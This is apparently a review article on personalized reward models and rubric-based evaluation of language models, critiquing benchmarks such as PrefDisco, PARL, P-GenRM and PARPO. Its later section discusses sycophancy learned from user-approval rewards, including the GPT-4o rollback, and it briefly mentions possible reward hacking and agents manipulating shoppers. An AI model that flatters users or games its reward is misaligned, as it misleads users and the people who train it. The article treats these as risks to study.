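Reward models and judges then tried to pick the preferred response, given only the question and the responses. Some of their accuracies, in per cent, are below.

| Evaluator | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.36 | 75.94 | 75.51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.45 | 70.88 | 66.76 |
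| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.28 | 70.68 | 73.56 |
| InternLM2 reward model, 7B | 65.97 | 71.69 | 74.95 |
| InternLM2 reward model, 20B | 63.23 | 67.34 | 67.13 |
| InternLM2 reward model, 1.8B | 48.50 | 58.95 | 55.77 |
| VPL (built for personalization) | 58.27 | 67.31 | 67.01 |
| PAL (built for personalization) | 48.76 | 49.34 | 51.49 |

The highest score, 75.94%, was on a single topic. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 74.8% over all 2,830 questions. The other general evaluators, except the smallest InternLM2 model, scored between 60% and 75% on each topic.

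The five reward models in the personalization group did worse, at 49% to 68%, but the test suits them badly. Such models usually learn from several choices by the same user, and here each user has only one question, so Ma and colleagues adapted them and trained them on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The table also reports versions labeled "without profile", which lacked the information the models were designed to use.

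Adding a profile to the personalized models raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. None of these versions was as accurate as Gemini-3-Flash without a profile. Adding the asker's old posts to the input lowered the general evaluators' accuracy. Using a planner to turn the posts into predicted criteria, as in LaMP-QA, reversed this loss and often raised accuracy above the level without a profile. Evaluators are apparently poor at inferring from a person's old questions what that person wants from a new one, and do better when another model has already spelled out those preferences.

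### How much of the gap is personal

Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1% when it received the asker's true criteria. Ma and colleagues say evaluators beat chance without a profile because personal criteria partly overlap with general ones, such as clear structure and practical advice. They argue that the remaining gap of more than 20 points corresponds to "genuinely personal preferences".

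If that is right, the personal share is larger than the gap suggests, because guesses are right half the time. Suppose general criteria settle a share g of the pairs and the evaluator guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = g + \frac{1-g}{2}$$

An accuracy of 75% gives g = 0.5, so personal criteria would decide about half the pairs.

The ratings cast doubt on the first part of the explanation. Annotators rated the rejected responses 0.40 to 0.67 points less helpful, and also less relevant and less accurate, so an evaluator could choose correctly just by noticing the better answer. However, the annotators could read the asker's criteria, which may have lowered their helpfulness ratings for responses that missed them. Simple classifiers trained on the benchmark's responses could also tell chosen and rejected responses apart 61% to 65% of the time using only stylistic features, such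 as common function words and sentence length. The reward models probably didn't depend much on wording, though, since paraphrasing every response changed their accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model beat the 20-billion-parameter one by 3 to 8 points with exactly the same information. A better evaluator might therefore close more of the gap without learning anything about the user, although the second part of the explanation assumes that evaluators fail only because they don't know the user. The near-perfect score with the true criteria doesn't rule out such an improvement, because the responses were written using those criteria as instructions.

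The paper's example, the first item in the society topic, shows what else can contribute to the gap. The question is "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The preferred response recommends an open conversation that proposes a change of direction. The rejected one suggests moving the research towards a more interesting discipline, but never addresses whether to tell the supervisor. Any competent prompt-specific rubric would require an answer to that question. Another of the asker's criteria, a comparison of proposed methodologies, is impossible to guess from the title but obvious from the description. Two students in the same position would be unlikely to disagree about either criterion as a matter of taste.

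The design can't reveal such disagreements, because no two users ask the same question and nobody in the data prefers the response labelled as rejected. Annotators, rather than the askers, judged how well each response met a list, and Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that the most reliable evaluator would be the person who posted the question. The 75% figure therefore measures how well an evaluator does without the asker's description, not how often shared criteria pick the wrong response for a real user. *CoPA*, by Su, Liu and colleagues, starts closer to real disagreement. It derives six factors for evaluating personalized answers from cases in which an individual's choice went against the community's consensus.

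### From benchmark scores to better responses

A reward model that does well on such pairs should also help improve responses. Ma and colleagues tested this with six reward models and a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters. In best-of-N selection, the policy wrote 16 responses and the reward model picked one. In a second test, they trained the policy on each reward model's scores with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. A judge then scored the results against the askers' criteria.

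| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The benchmark identified the best reward model, but it put the model that came second in both tests in last place. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Two earlier sets of personalized preference data had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. The paper calls benchmark accuracy "a faithful predictor" of a reward model's effect on a policy, which is too strong for correlations this low among six models. Two of the trained policies scored lower on average than the untrained one. The training had no penalty for drifting from the original model, so reward hacking may have affected the ranking.

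### One response, two users

A benchmark can test for conflicting preferences by giving several users the same task. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated users. It took 100 problems from each of ten existing benchmarks, in subjects from competition mathematics to social reasoning, and assigned each problem ten personas from a pool of 100. Language models wrote the personas, decided which attributes of an explanation would matter to each persona, and set a preferred value and a weight for each attribute.

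The scoring levels then depend on the preferred value. For a user who wants simple terminology (2 on a scale of 1 to 5), plain language throughout earns 5 points and heavy jargon earns 1. For a user who wants technical terminology, the levels would be the other way round. If v_j is the preferred value for attribute j, w_j its weight and g_j the points that response r earns, the response's alignment with the user is

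$$\mathrm{PrefAlign}(r) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(r, v_j)$$

One of the paper's problems is to find how many students at a party like to dance. The simulated user is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old floral designer from Hanoi, with 23 preferences. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved the problem correctly with step-by-step algebra. The solution earned 5 points on six criteria, including the clarity of its steps, 3 points on seven, and 1 point on the other ten, because it lacked a diagram, a story and a gardening analogy, among other things. Its overall score was 2.82.

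A second user might share Lan's other 13 preferences but want bare algebra without these extras. The ten criteria carry 0.38 of the weight, and the same solution would earn 5 points on each instead of 1, so its total would be 2.82 + 0.38 × 4 = 4.34. A solution that added all the extras Lan wants and was otherwise just as good would score 4.34 from Lan and 2.82 from the second user. Both solutions reach the right answer, but no shared rubric can rank them correctly for both people.

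Li, Bose and colleagues tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in three conditions. The model received only the problem (baseline), could first question the simulated user for up to five turns (discovery), or received the full list of preferences (oracle). They measured how much of the possible improvement the questions achieved:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{discovery} - \text{baseline}}{\text{oracle} - \text{baseline}}$$

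The result was negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%), meaning that trying to personalize made the average response fit worse than a generic one. Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better (correlation 0.445). Some questions were also irrelevant. When one user wanted help describing a character who retakes a test, Gemini 1.5 Flash asked about the kind of test and the score the character wanted, but nothing about the user.

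Personalizing also reduced accuracy. Models solved 65.2% of the problems in the baseline condition, 61.8% when given the full list of preferences, and 60.1% after asking questions. Accuracy fell most in competition mathematics, but improved on one test of common sense. A reward for fitting the user would therefore still need a shared criterion for correctness.

#### Doubts about the simulated preferences

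*PrefDisco* shows that models often fail to discover or satisfy specified preferences, but it does not show that real people have those preferences. For example, a language model assigned a florist a preference for gardening analogies in a problem about percentages, but a real florist might find them patronising.

Three annotators judged which attributes were relevant in 20 scenarios, with moderate agreement. The paper also reports a figure of 61.5%, which its appendix describes as the annotators' average agreement with their own majority vote, but with three people and two options that average can't fall below two thirds. The figure may instead be how often the model's choice of attributes matched the majority, which would put it not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper describes no human check of the preferred values or the final scores.

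Some of the judge's verdicts are also doubtful. Given the full list of preferences for the question about the test, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote phrases such as "Inference Comfort: 3" into its answer. The judge, GPT-4.1, cited these references to the user's preferences as evidence of a good fit. It scored this answer 3.96 and the one the model gave after asking questions 3.24.

### Personalized research reports

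Preferences can differ more for research reports, because a user's background affects what the report should cover as well as how it should explain it. For *Towards Personalized Deep Research*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 volunteers, who described their real circumstances and picked tasks relevant to them. Each of the 50 tasks is paired with five of these users, giving 250 combinations. For each combination, a language model sets the weights and writes criteria in four areas: the user's goals, content, presentation and practicality. The same report on applying for a PhD can therefore score differently for a student and for someone with a job.

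A second score measures quality without regard to the user, and a third measures factual reliability. The overall result is the unweighted average of the three, so a system can raise it by writing better reports without adapting them to the user. The users are real volunteers, but professional annotators simulated their day-to-day conversations with an assistant, and the volunteers' own verdicts don't count toward the score.

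The four tasks in *Personalized Deep Research* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are to write a paper's abstract, a Reddit post, a report or a speech for a real author, given that author's earlier work. A judge compares the result with what the author actually wrote. The table gives scores out of 10 for abstracts.

| System | Comprehensiveness | Readability | Personal fit of content | Personal fit of presentation |
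|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 6.10 | 7.95 | 5.20 | 7.05 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 5.30 | 7.40 | 5.40 | 7.55 |
| The paper's own system | 5.82 | 7.71 | 7.82 | 9.51 |

Perplexity's agent had the best general scores of the three commercial systems but the worst personal fit. In the report-writing task, it scored 9.20 for comprehensiveness but only 4.25 for the personal fit of its content. A system can therefore do well on general quality and badly on personal fit, at least as judged by DeepSeek-R1, which is also the model behind the paper's own system. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the commercial agents' low scores to their reliance on the web, which doesn't contain the author's private material. Resemblance to an author's past writing is a reasonable goal for a ghostwritten speech, but it is weak evidence of what the same person would want to read.

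### Simulated users against real ones

The main advantage of synthetic pairs and simulated users is that the designer knows the right answer. Researchers can use them to test whether an evaluator ignores a stated preference, whether a model asks too few questions, or whether two sets of preferences require different responses. But the designer also decides how often preferences conflict and how much the users mind, so these benchmarks can't measure either among real people.

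*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared results from simulated and real users. Its system, MyScholarQA, infers a researcher's interests from a handful of papers, suggests ways to tailor a report, and writes it. With simulated users, judges who saw the user's profile preferred the tailored suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. In an early trial, five real users liked tailored and generic suggestions about equally often, at around 60%, although all five preferred the personalized reports to generic ones.

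The researchers then interviewed 21 people who regularly use such tools. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the system's output, but their complaints revealed nine common problems that the automatic measures had missed. For example, some tailored suggestions were so narrow that they would have excluded useful material, and some profiles treated a detail from one paper as true of all the person's work.

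Finally, Balepur and colleagues checked whether four language models could predict the complaints. Each model saw the same context as the user, along with a definition of the problem and six examples. For every output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always answering "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that. The models had not been trained on these users' choices, and the paper leaves open whether a reward model trained on more of this feedback could do better.

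## Experiments with criteria and rewards fitted to each user

General-purpose models often fail to infer from a profile what a person wants. Models trained on people's own texts or choices might do better, and several recent experiments have tried this. Most test whether personal criteria can predict what someone will write or choose. Fewer use those criteria to train a policy, so there is less evidence that they improve the responses a user receives.

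### Criteria from a person's own writing

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* introduces PARL, which trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write criteria for one person. The model receives up to ten of that person's most recent texts and writes criteria that each describe one habit of style, structure or content. For a hypothetical film reviewer, the criteria might include "opens with a verdict" or "names the lead actors".

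A judge then checks every criterion against the same texts. If H is the set of texts, PARL keeps criterion r only if

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y\in H}\mathbb{1}[y\text{ meets }r]\ \ge\ \tau$$

A criterion is kept only if the share of the person's texts that meet it reaches a threshold τ. With τ = 1, a single exception rules it out. The rule removes invented habits and habits that appear only once or twice. But it tests each criterion on the texts the criterion came from, so it can't show that the person's next text will follow the habit.

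The rule also keeps criteria that almost any competent writer would meet, such as staying on topic. PARL therefore uses GRPO to train the generator to tell the person's next text, y\*, from imitations by five systems. Some of these systems know nothing about the user, and others were trained on users' texts. Let S(y) be the judge's average probability that text y meets a criterion in the rubric. The margin objective multiplies one term for each imitation y′ in the set N:

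$$\Gamma=\prod_{y'\in N}\sigma\big(\kappa\,[S(y^*)-S(y')]\big)$$

The logistic function σ turns each gap into a number between 0 and 1, and κ = 20 makes it sensitive to small gaps. If the real text scores 0.1 higher than all five imitations, each term is 0.88 and the product is 0.53. If one imitation ties with the real text and the other four still trail by 0.1, the product falls to 0.30. If all five tie, it is 0.03.

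A version called PARL-A also multiplies the reward by S(y\*), so the person's own text has to score well in absolute terms. PARL-B uses the margin without this factor. Both versions halve the reward for a rubric with only one criterion.

The researchers tested the criteria on product reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. A text passed only if it met every criterion in its author's rubric. The table gives the percentage of people's own new texts that passed, then the percentage for the best of seven systems that imitated their writing.

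| Source of the criteria | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B model | 93.1 / 93.0 | 89.2 / 89.9 | 80.4 / 81.6 |
| Untrained 235B model | 79.4 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 83.6 | 76.5 / 78.7 |
| 8B model trained without the margin | 100 / 100 | 95.4 / 98.5 | 99.8 / 99.9 |
| PARL-A | 93.1 / 90.5 | 84.8 / 77.0 | 83.2 / 81.4 |
| PARL-B | 93.0 / 92.7 | 86.0 / 82.4 | 80.4 / 75.0 |

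Without the margin, training produced criteria that nearly every text met. Only the two full versions put the person's own text ahead in all three tasks. They also produced a usable rubric for at least 99% of users, while the untrained 8-billion-parameter model did so for only 49% of the reviewers.

The leads over the best imitation are small, between 0.3 and 7.8 points. PARL-A's criteria separated people from generic output much more easily, with only 27% of reviews written without information about the user passing. The best imitator in each task was also one of the five systems used in training, so the generator may have learned some of those systems' quirks rather than the user's habits. This can't fully explain the review results, because two other trained systems not used in that training passed only about 87% of the time.

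Between 7% and 17% of people's new texts failed at least one of PARL-A's criteria for that person, although every criterion had passed the consistency check.

### Writing like someone and writing for them

PARL treats a person's past writing as evidence of what that person wants. This assumption suits a model that ghostwrites better than one that answers questions. If a reviewer's last ten reviews are all under 80 words, an 80-word limit would pass the consistency check, but the same person might want a long, detailed comparison before buying a camera. People may also ask for help because they don't want a text to sound like their earlier ones. The PARL paper concedes that only users can define their own preferences and calls the rubric a proxy.

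Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, rely on resemblance even more directly. They train a small ranking model to predict how much a response's wording will overlap with what the user actually wrote, then use it to pick from many sampled responses. The ranking model has at most 30 million parameters, yet on all nine datasets its picks overlapped more with the user's text than those of four general reward models with about 8 billion parameters each. General reward models are evidently poor at recognising a person's voice. But a response that makes the user's point in different words scores low on this measure, and no user said which response they preferred. The ranking model also works from the generator's internal states and outputs a single number, so it has no criteria that a user could read and correct.

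### Criteria from past choices

Choices between responses are more direct evidence of what a person likes to receive. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that usually sees three of a user's past choices, each with the chosen and the rejected response. Given a new question, the model describes what the user probably wants in that situation, writes weighted criteria, and scores the candidate responses against them.

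The training has three stages. The model first learns to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. It is then trained with GRPO, earning 1 point when it scores the response the user chose above the rejected one, and up to half a point when a judge finds that its reasoning covers the user's stated or inferred preferences. In the last stage, the share of difficult pairs gradually rises and the model is rewarded only for choosing correctly.

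P-GenRM changes its criteria and their weights with the situation, even for the same user. When one user asked for music recommendations, it gave 30 of 100 points to helpfulness, 20 to accuracy and 15 to clear writing. When that user asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, helpfulness stayed at 30, accuracy rose to 25 and clear writing to 20, and a new criterion for exploring several philosophical viewpoints received 15. Most of the points in both rubrics go to qualities that almost anyone would want, so the personalization is largely in the weights.

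The tests use choices made by real people: 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 720 participants in PRISM, a study of conversations that often concern values and controversial topics. The table shows how often each method picked the response the user had chosen. All the methods are based on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
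| Untrained judge with past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Shared reward model trained on pooled choices | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| The same, with a written description of the user | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |

The shared reward model is a strong baseline. It uses no information about the individual user, yet P-GenRM beat it by only 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. Three other reward models designed for personalisation scored between 57% and 58%, well below the shared model. Such models also trailed general evaluators on Personalized RewardBench. Fitting a reward to a user helps only if the benefit of information about that user outweighs the loss from training on less data.

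#### Borrowing from similar users

P-GenRM can also use other people's preferences when it scores a response. The researchers grouped users into 50 clusters based on P-GenRM's descriptions of their preferences. For a new question, the system finds the user's cluster and selects the n most similar users. It scores each response m times with criteria inferred from the user's own choices and once with each similar user's criteria, then adds the two averages:

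$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m}s_x^{\text{own}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}s_w^{\text{similar}}$$

As written, the formula gives similar users as a group as much influence as the user. Suppose response A scores 70 and B scores 60 on the user's own criteria, while A scores 55 and B scores 75 on the similar users' criteria. The totals are 125 for A and 135 for B, so B wins even though A scores higher on the user's own criteria.

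| Scorings with the user's criteria | Scorings with similar users' criteria | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 8 | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Replacing half of a user's 16 scorings with those of similar users added about one point on each dataset, which on Chatbot Arena is less than the standard error of roughly 1.7 points. Repeating the user's own scoring 32 times did almost as well as the best combination. Using 16 similar users instead of eight removed the gain, presumably because the additional users were less similar. Scorings from similar users alone predicted the user's choices much worse than the user's own history did, and on PRISM they also did worse than the shared reward model.

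Zhang, Lin and colleagues then used P-GenRM to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Three language models, given each user's past choices, rated from 1 to 5 how well the responses suited the user. The average rose from 2.95 to 3.35, above the 3.16 of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training. This is one of the few tests that use a user-specific rubric to train a policy. However, the researchers didn't train a second policy on the shared reward model, so some or all of the gain might have come from better answers in general.

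### A simulated user who writes the rubric

Personal criteria can also guide revisions without any training. In *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025), a 70-billion-parameter model does every step of writing a story for a particular reader. It writes a first draft with no information about the reader. It then describes the reader's tastes from past ratings or choices, takes on the reader's role, and writes three to five criteria. For up to seven rounds, the simulated reader scores the draft on each criterion and suggests changes, and the model revises the story.

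In a dataset of long story plots, each user's history was a single past choice between two plots. A judge preferred PREFINE's stories 67% of the time to stories written by just adding that choice to the prompt. It preferred them 83% of the time to stories revised over the same number of rounds with a fixed rubric for general story quality. These rates exclude comparisons in which the judge changed its answer when the order of the stories was reversed, an average of 499 out of 955. Counting those as ties lowers the 67% to about 58%.

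The written criteria seem to matter more than the description of the reader. The full system won 69% of comparisons with a version that had no rubric, but only 51% with a version that had a rubric and no description. The rubric made no such difference on a second dataset, of short synopses of films, where the full system scored 7.49 out of 10 and two versions without a rubric scored 7.49 and 7.53. Ueda and Takayanagi point out that short texts leave less room for revision and that judges tend to give similar scores to everything.

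PREFINE was also tested with real readers. Fourteen graduate students rated some stories to establish their tastes, and then each ranked four sets of three new stories. PREFINE's average rank was 1.35, compared with 1.98 for revision with the fixed rubric and 2.67 for putting the history in the prompt. Readers preferred revision aimed at their own tastes to revision aimed at general quality. The study had no version without a rubric, so it can't show whether the written criteria were responsible.

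Each round of revision on the long plots adds about 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and the system repeats this for every story. A policy trained on user-specific rubrics would avoid these extra tokens, but training it would require compute.

### Separate rewards for quality and preference

Zhang, Li and colleagues, whose Tokyo example illustrated the drawback of using one reward for everyone, train agents that use tools such as calendars and shopping sites. Their method, PARPO, gives each attempt at a task a general reward for whether the agent completed the task by sensible steps and a personal reward for how well the result suits the user.

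A language model supplies part of the personal reward. The rest comes from learned embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the user and the agent's action. The closer the two lists are in direction, the higher the reward. The researchers trained separate components for "interest" and "conformity", to distinguish what a user likes from what the user chooses because it is popular. But in the loss functions as printed, the popularity weight is a constant added to the total, so it does not affect what either component learns. Nobody could notice such a problem by looking at the embeddings, whereas a user can say whether a written criterion such as "suggests vegan products" is right.

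#### How pooling users can distort an update

The researchers argue that ordinary GRPO misjudges responses when users' rewards fall in different ranges. Suppose user A's two responses earn 0.2 and 0.4, and user B's earn 0.7 and 0.9. The four rewards together have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

| Response | Personal reward | Advantage, users pooled | Advantage, users separate |
|---|---|---|---|
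| A's worse response | 0.2 | −1.30 | −1 |
| A's better response | 0.4 | −0.56 | +1 |
| B's worse response | 0.7 | +0.56 | −1 |
| B's better response | 0.9 | +1.30 | +1 |

Pooling the scores of users A and B makes A's better response less likely and B's worse response more likely. The policy learns which user gives high scores instead of what either user prefers.

Each GRPO group shares one prompt, though, and in these experiments the prompt includes the user's profile. Each group so contains responses for only one user, and ordinary GRPO would produce the last column without any correction. The distortion arises only if a developer puts different users in the same group or normalises rewards across them. The proof in *From Correctness to Preference* compares PARPO with a baseline averaged over all users who ask the same question, which doesn't match this setup.

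PARPO's running baseline still changes the updates, but in a different way. For each user, the system keeps a running mean m and variance v of past personal rewards. The personal advantage of response i is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-b}{\sqrt{v}},\qquad b=\max\big(\bar R,\ m-\gamma\sqrt{v}\big)$$

where R̄ is the group's mean reward and γ sets how far below the user's usual level the baseline may fall. PARPO then adds this to the ordinary advantage for the general reward, with a weight on each.

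Suppose a user's rewards usually average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and γ is 1. If two new responses earn 0.70 and 0.72, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, while PARPO gives them −0.1 and +0.1. If they earn 0.2 and 0.4 instead, PARPO's baseline is 0.6 and its advantages are −4 and −2, so training discourages both responses. That is reasonable if the policy did badly, but it could also penalise the best possible response to an unusually hard request.

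#### Results for the agents

ETAPP is a benchmark for personal assistants with 16 invented users. A judge scores procedure, personal fit and initiative from 0 to 5 each. The overall score is their sum, rescaled to between 0 and 1. ETAPP-Hard adds tasks that require several kinds of tool. In SJAgent, the agent writes market reports for merchants on a large Chinese trading platform. The table gives overall scores for the 8-billion-parameter agents. SkillRL, the strongest competitor on average, stores successful strategies for reuse.

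| Training | ETAPP | ETAPP-Hard | SJAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.746 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| SkillRL | 0.779 | 0.733 | 0.793 |
| Full system with PARPO | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.827 |

The competing methods also received a personal reward where the benchmark provided one, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the full system has its own memory of skills linked to users. Tests with a 4-billion-parameter agent on ETAPP removed one part of the system at a time.

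| Version | Overall | Personal fit (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.771 | 4.23 |
| GRPO instead of PARPO | 0.723 | 3.93 |
| Separate rewards, no running baseline | 0.725 | 3.90 |
| No general reward | 0.720 | 3.77 |
| No personal reward | 0.721 | 3.75 |
| No learned embeddings in the reward | 0.760 | 4.00 |
| No memory of skills | 0.701 | 3.66 |

Separating the two rewards barely helped until the researchers also used the running baseline. Each group already belonged to one user, so that benefit probably came from steadier updates rather than from separating different users' data. Dropping the general reward lowered personal fit about as much as dropping the personal reward did, so an agent apparently has to do the task well before its choices can suit anyone. The learned embeddings contributed little. Removing only the "interest" component lowered the overall score to 0.719,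 compared with 0.760 without any embeddings, which suggests that keeping only the other half of this reward was worse than removing it all.

ETAPP-Hard is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The researchers generated 200 tasks, paired each with all 16 users, and split the 3,200 pairs at random into training and test sets, so every test user and nearly every test task also appeared in training, though in different pairs. A language model wrote the points that define good personalisation to suit one particular user. The paper describes no step that rewrites them for the other 15, so the judge may have graded many answers against another user's preferences.

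On SJAgent, little of PARPO's improvement was in personalization. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 3.14 out of 4 for matching the merchant's profile, compared with 3.11 for the best competing method. Its lead was larger for grounding claims in evidence (3.41 against 3.13). In a separate blind test, 15 experts rated answers to 20 ETAPP tasks and gave PARPO the highest average, with its largest lead on relevance to the user. However, the experts were judging on behalf of invented users rather than for themselves.

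### Short histories and private data

Personalizing a reward model with only one or two of a user's past choices can make it less accurate than a shared model. P-GenRM predicted Chatbot Arena choices 59.8% of the time with one past choice per user and 64.6% with two, while the shared reward model reached 67.2%. P-GenRM's accuracy rose to 72.7% with three choices and stayed there with four. These results suggest that developers should use shared criteria until a user has made about three choices.

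PARL needed more examples from each person. With two past reviews, its criteria still scored the best imitation 0.7 points higher than the person's own text. The person's text scored higher by 0.2 points with five reviews, 1.9 with eight and 2.6 with ten. Texts are probably less informative than choices because they don't include a rejected alternative. PARL also assumes that tastes stay the same, so a longer history might add outdated habits as well as useful evidence.

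Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested P-GenRM on unfamiliar users by giving it three earlier questions from each person in LaMP-QA. It ranked six answering models in each of three topics, and the researchers compared its rankings with ones based on the askers' criteria. The average rank correlation was 0.638, slightly above the 0.619 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. That lead is equivalent to swapping two adjacent models in one of the three rankings.

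Stated preferences could make up for a short history, but Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* that they are rare, though informative. Developers therefore tend to infer preferences from behaviour, which means storing more of what people write and choose. Ueda and Takayanagi present PREFINE as more private because it doesn't train a model on a user's data, but the model still has to process the user's history to write the criteria. P-GenRM uses personal data more widely, since one person's past choices help to score answers for similar users. Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend privacy protection and user control over preference data, but they didn't test either.

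### When users like flattery or mistakes

The main objection to personal rewards is that people sometimes prefer an answer that is bad for them. A user may choose a reply that praises a weak business plan over one that points out the error in its budget. A reward fitted to those choices would teach the policy to praise the next plan too. Pooled feedback has the same weakness, but it includes other people's choices, which can dilute one user's taste for agreement, while a reward based only on that user's choices does not.

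This danger has already appeared with rewards based on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The ratings were pooled across users, so the case doesn't show how much worse a reward fitted to one person would be.

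None of the experiments with personal rewards measured whether the policy became more flattering, or whether users who liked agreement received less accurate answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues do warn that personalised agents could reinforce stereotypes, narrow what people see, or manipulate shoppers to keep them engaged.

These methods offer little protection against rewarding harmful answers. PARL's consistency rule tests only whether a habit is persistent, so if all ten of someone's posts credit a supplement with curing an illness, a criterion requiring that claim would pass. P-GenRM gave safety only 5 of 100 points in both of its example rubrics, in one case explicitly because the user hadn't raised safety concerns. Three past choices about music and meditation are weak evidence of how much someone cares about safety. With only 5 points at stake, a dangerous answer could make up for failing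 the safety criterion completely by being slightly more helpful.

But personal criteria don't always work against accuracy. The same user had asked for correct information, and P-GenRM assigned 20 to 25 points to accuracy. Many people also want to be told about the error in their budget.

The usual reply is to personalise only part of the reward and keep shared criteria for accuracy and safety. PARPO is already structured to allow this, and its results suggest that a personal reward need not lower general quality. For example, the SJAgent reports became better grounded in evidence than those of competing methods. PREFINE's stories were about as good by general standards as those revised with the fixed rubric. A judge scored them 0.30 points lower, with an uncertainty range from 0.93 lower to 0.32 higher.

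Even if the general and personal rewards are computed separately, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other when they are added. Suppose the flattering reply to the business plan has a general advantage of −1 and a personal advantage of +1.4. With equal weights the total is +0.4, so training makes flattery more common. Doubling the weight of the general reward changes the total to −0.6, but it could become positive again for a user who likes praise more. It is safer to give the personal reward only to replies that pass the shared criteria for accuracy and safety. This requires a judge that detects the error in the budget, and weak judges often credit responses for criteria they don't meet.

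Even with a veto, the user's preferences would shape much of the answer. One person may want the error stated bluntly in the first line, and another may want to read about the plan's strengths before the budget. Both replies can be accurate. With written criteria, a developer can allow "mentions strengths first" and reject "agrees with the user's conclusions", and the user can see which criteria the system applies.

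## Studies of people choosing and revising their own criteria

If users can see which criteria a system applies to them, they can correct them or write their own. Developers then don't have to infer everything from users' past texts and choices. But people often struggle to say what they want before they have seen any responses, and they may want something different a month later.

### Writing a rubric with help

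With *iRULER*, a user describes a writing task, names the criteria and sets their weights. Each criterion has three to six levels, whereas most rubric rewards use yes-or-no criteria. The user describes what a text must do to reach each level, and GPT-4.1 can suggest criteria and draft these descriptions.

The same model then grades the user's rubric with a fixed "rubric-of-rubrics". The model checks whether the criteria measure essential things without overlapping, whether neighbouring levels are clearly different, and whether the descriptions refer to observable features instead of opinions. The user can click on any level of the rubric-of-rubrics to read why their rubric did or didn't reach it. They can also request a revised rubric that would reach a higher level, and adopt it with one click.

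Next, the user applies the rubric to a draft. The score is again a weighted sum, but a criterion can add part of its weight, so level 3 of 5 adds three fifths. With weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3, the score is 15 + 8 + 18 + 15 = 56 out of 100. If a score looks wrong, the user can change the rubric.

The researchers tested the two halves of the system separately, almost entirely with university students. In one experiment, 48 people revised short essays using a standard rubric rather than their own criteria. In the other, 36 people each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for public speaking. Both experiments compared three kinds of feedback: an overall score with a general comment, a rubric with scores but no explanations, and the full system.

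| Measure | General comment | Scored rubric | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in essays (points out of 100) | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Increase in what people could improve unaided | 4.2 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Helpfulness for revising essays (−3 to +3) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Quality of finished rubrics (out of 100) | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |
| Helpfulness for writing rubrics (−3 to +3) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

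GPT-4.1 scored the quality of both the essays and the rubrics. The essay scores seem fairly reliable, because two English tutors who graded half the essays agreed closely with the model (a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). No experts checked the rubric scores, and the full system's suggestions are designed to satisfy the same rubric-of-rubrics that GPT-4.1 used for scoring. The score of 86.3 therefore shows that the rubrics were clearly written, but it doesn't measure how much users cared about the criteria in them.

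The helpfulness ratings also need caution. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's impressions of a language model changed according to whether it met their expectations, not how well they did on the task. The *iRULER* paper says users found the system more controllable, but their sense of control didn't differ significantly between the kinds of feedback in either experiment.

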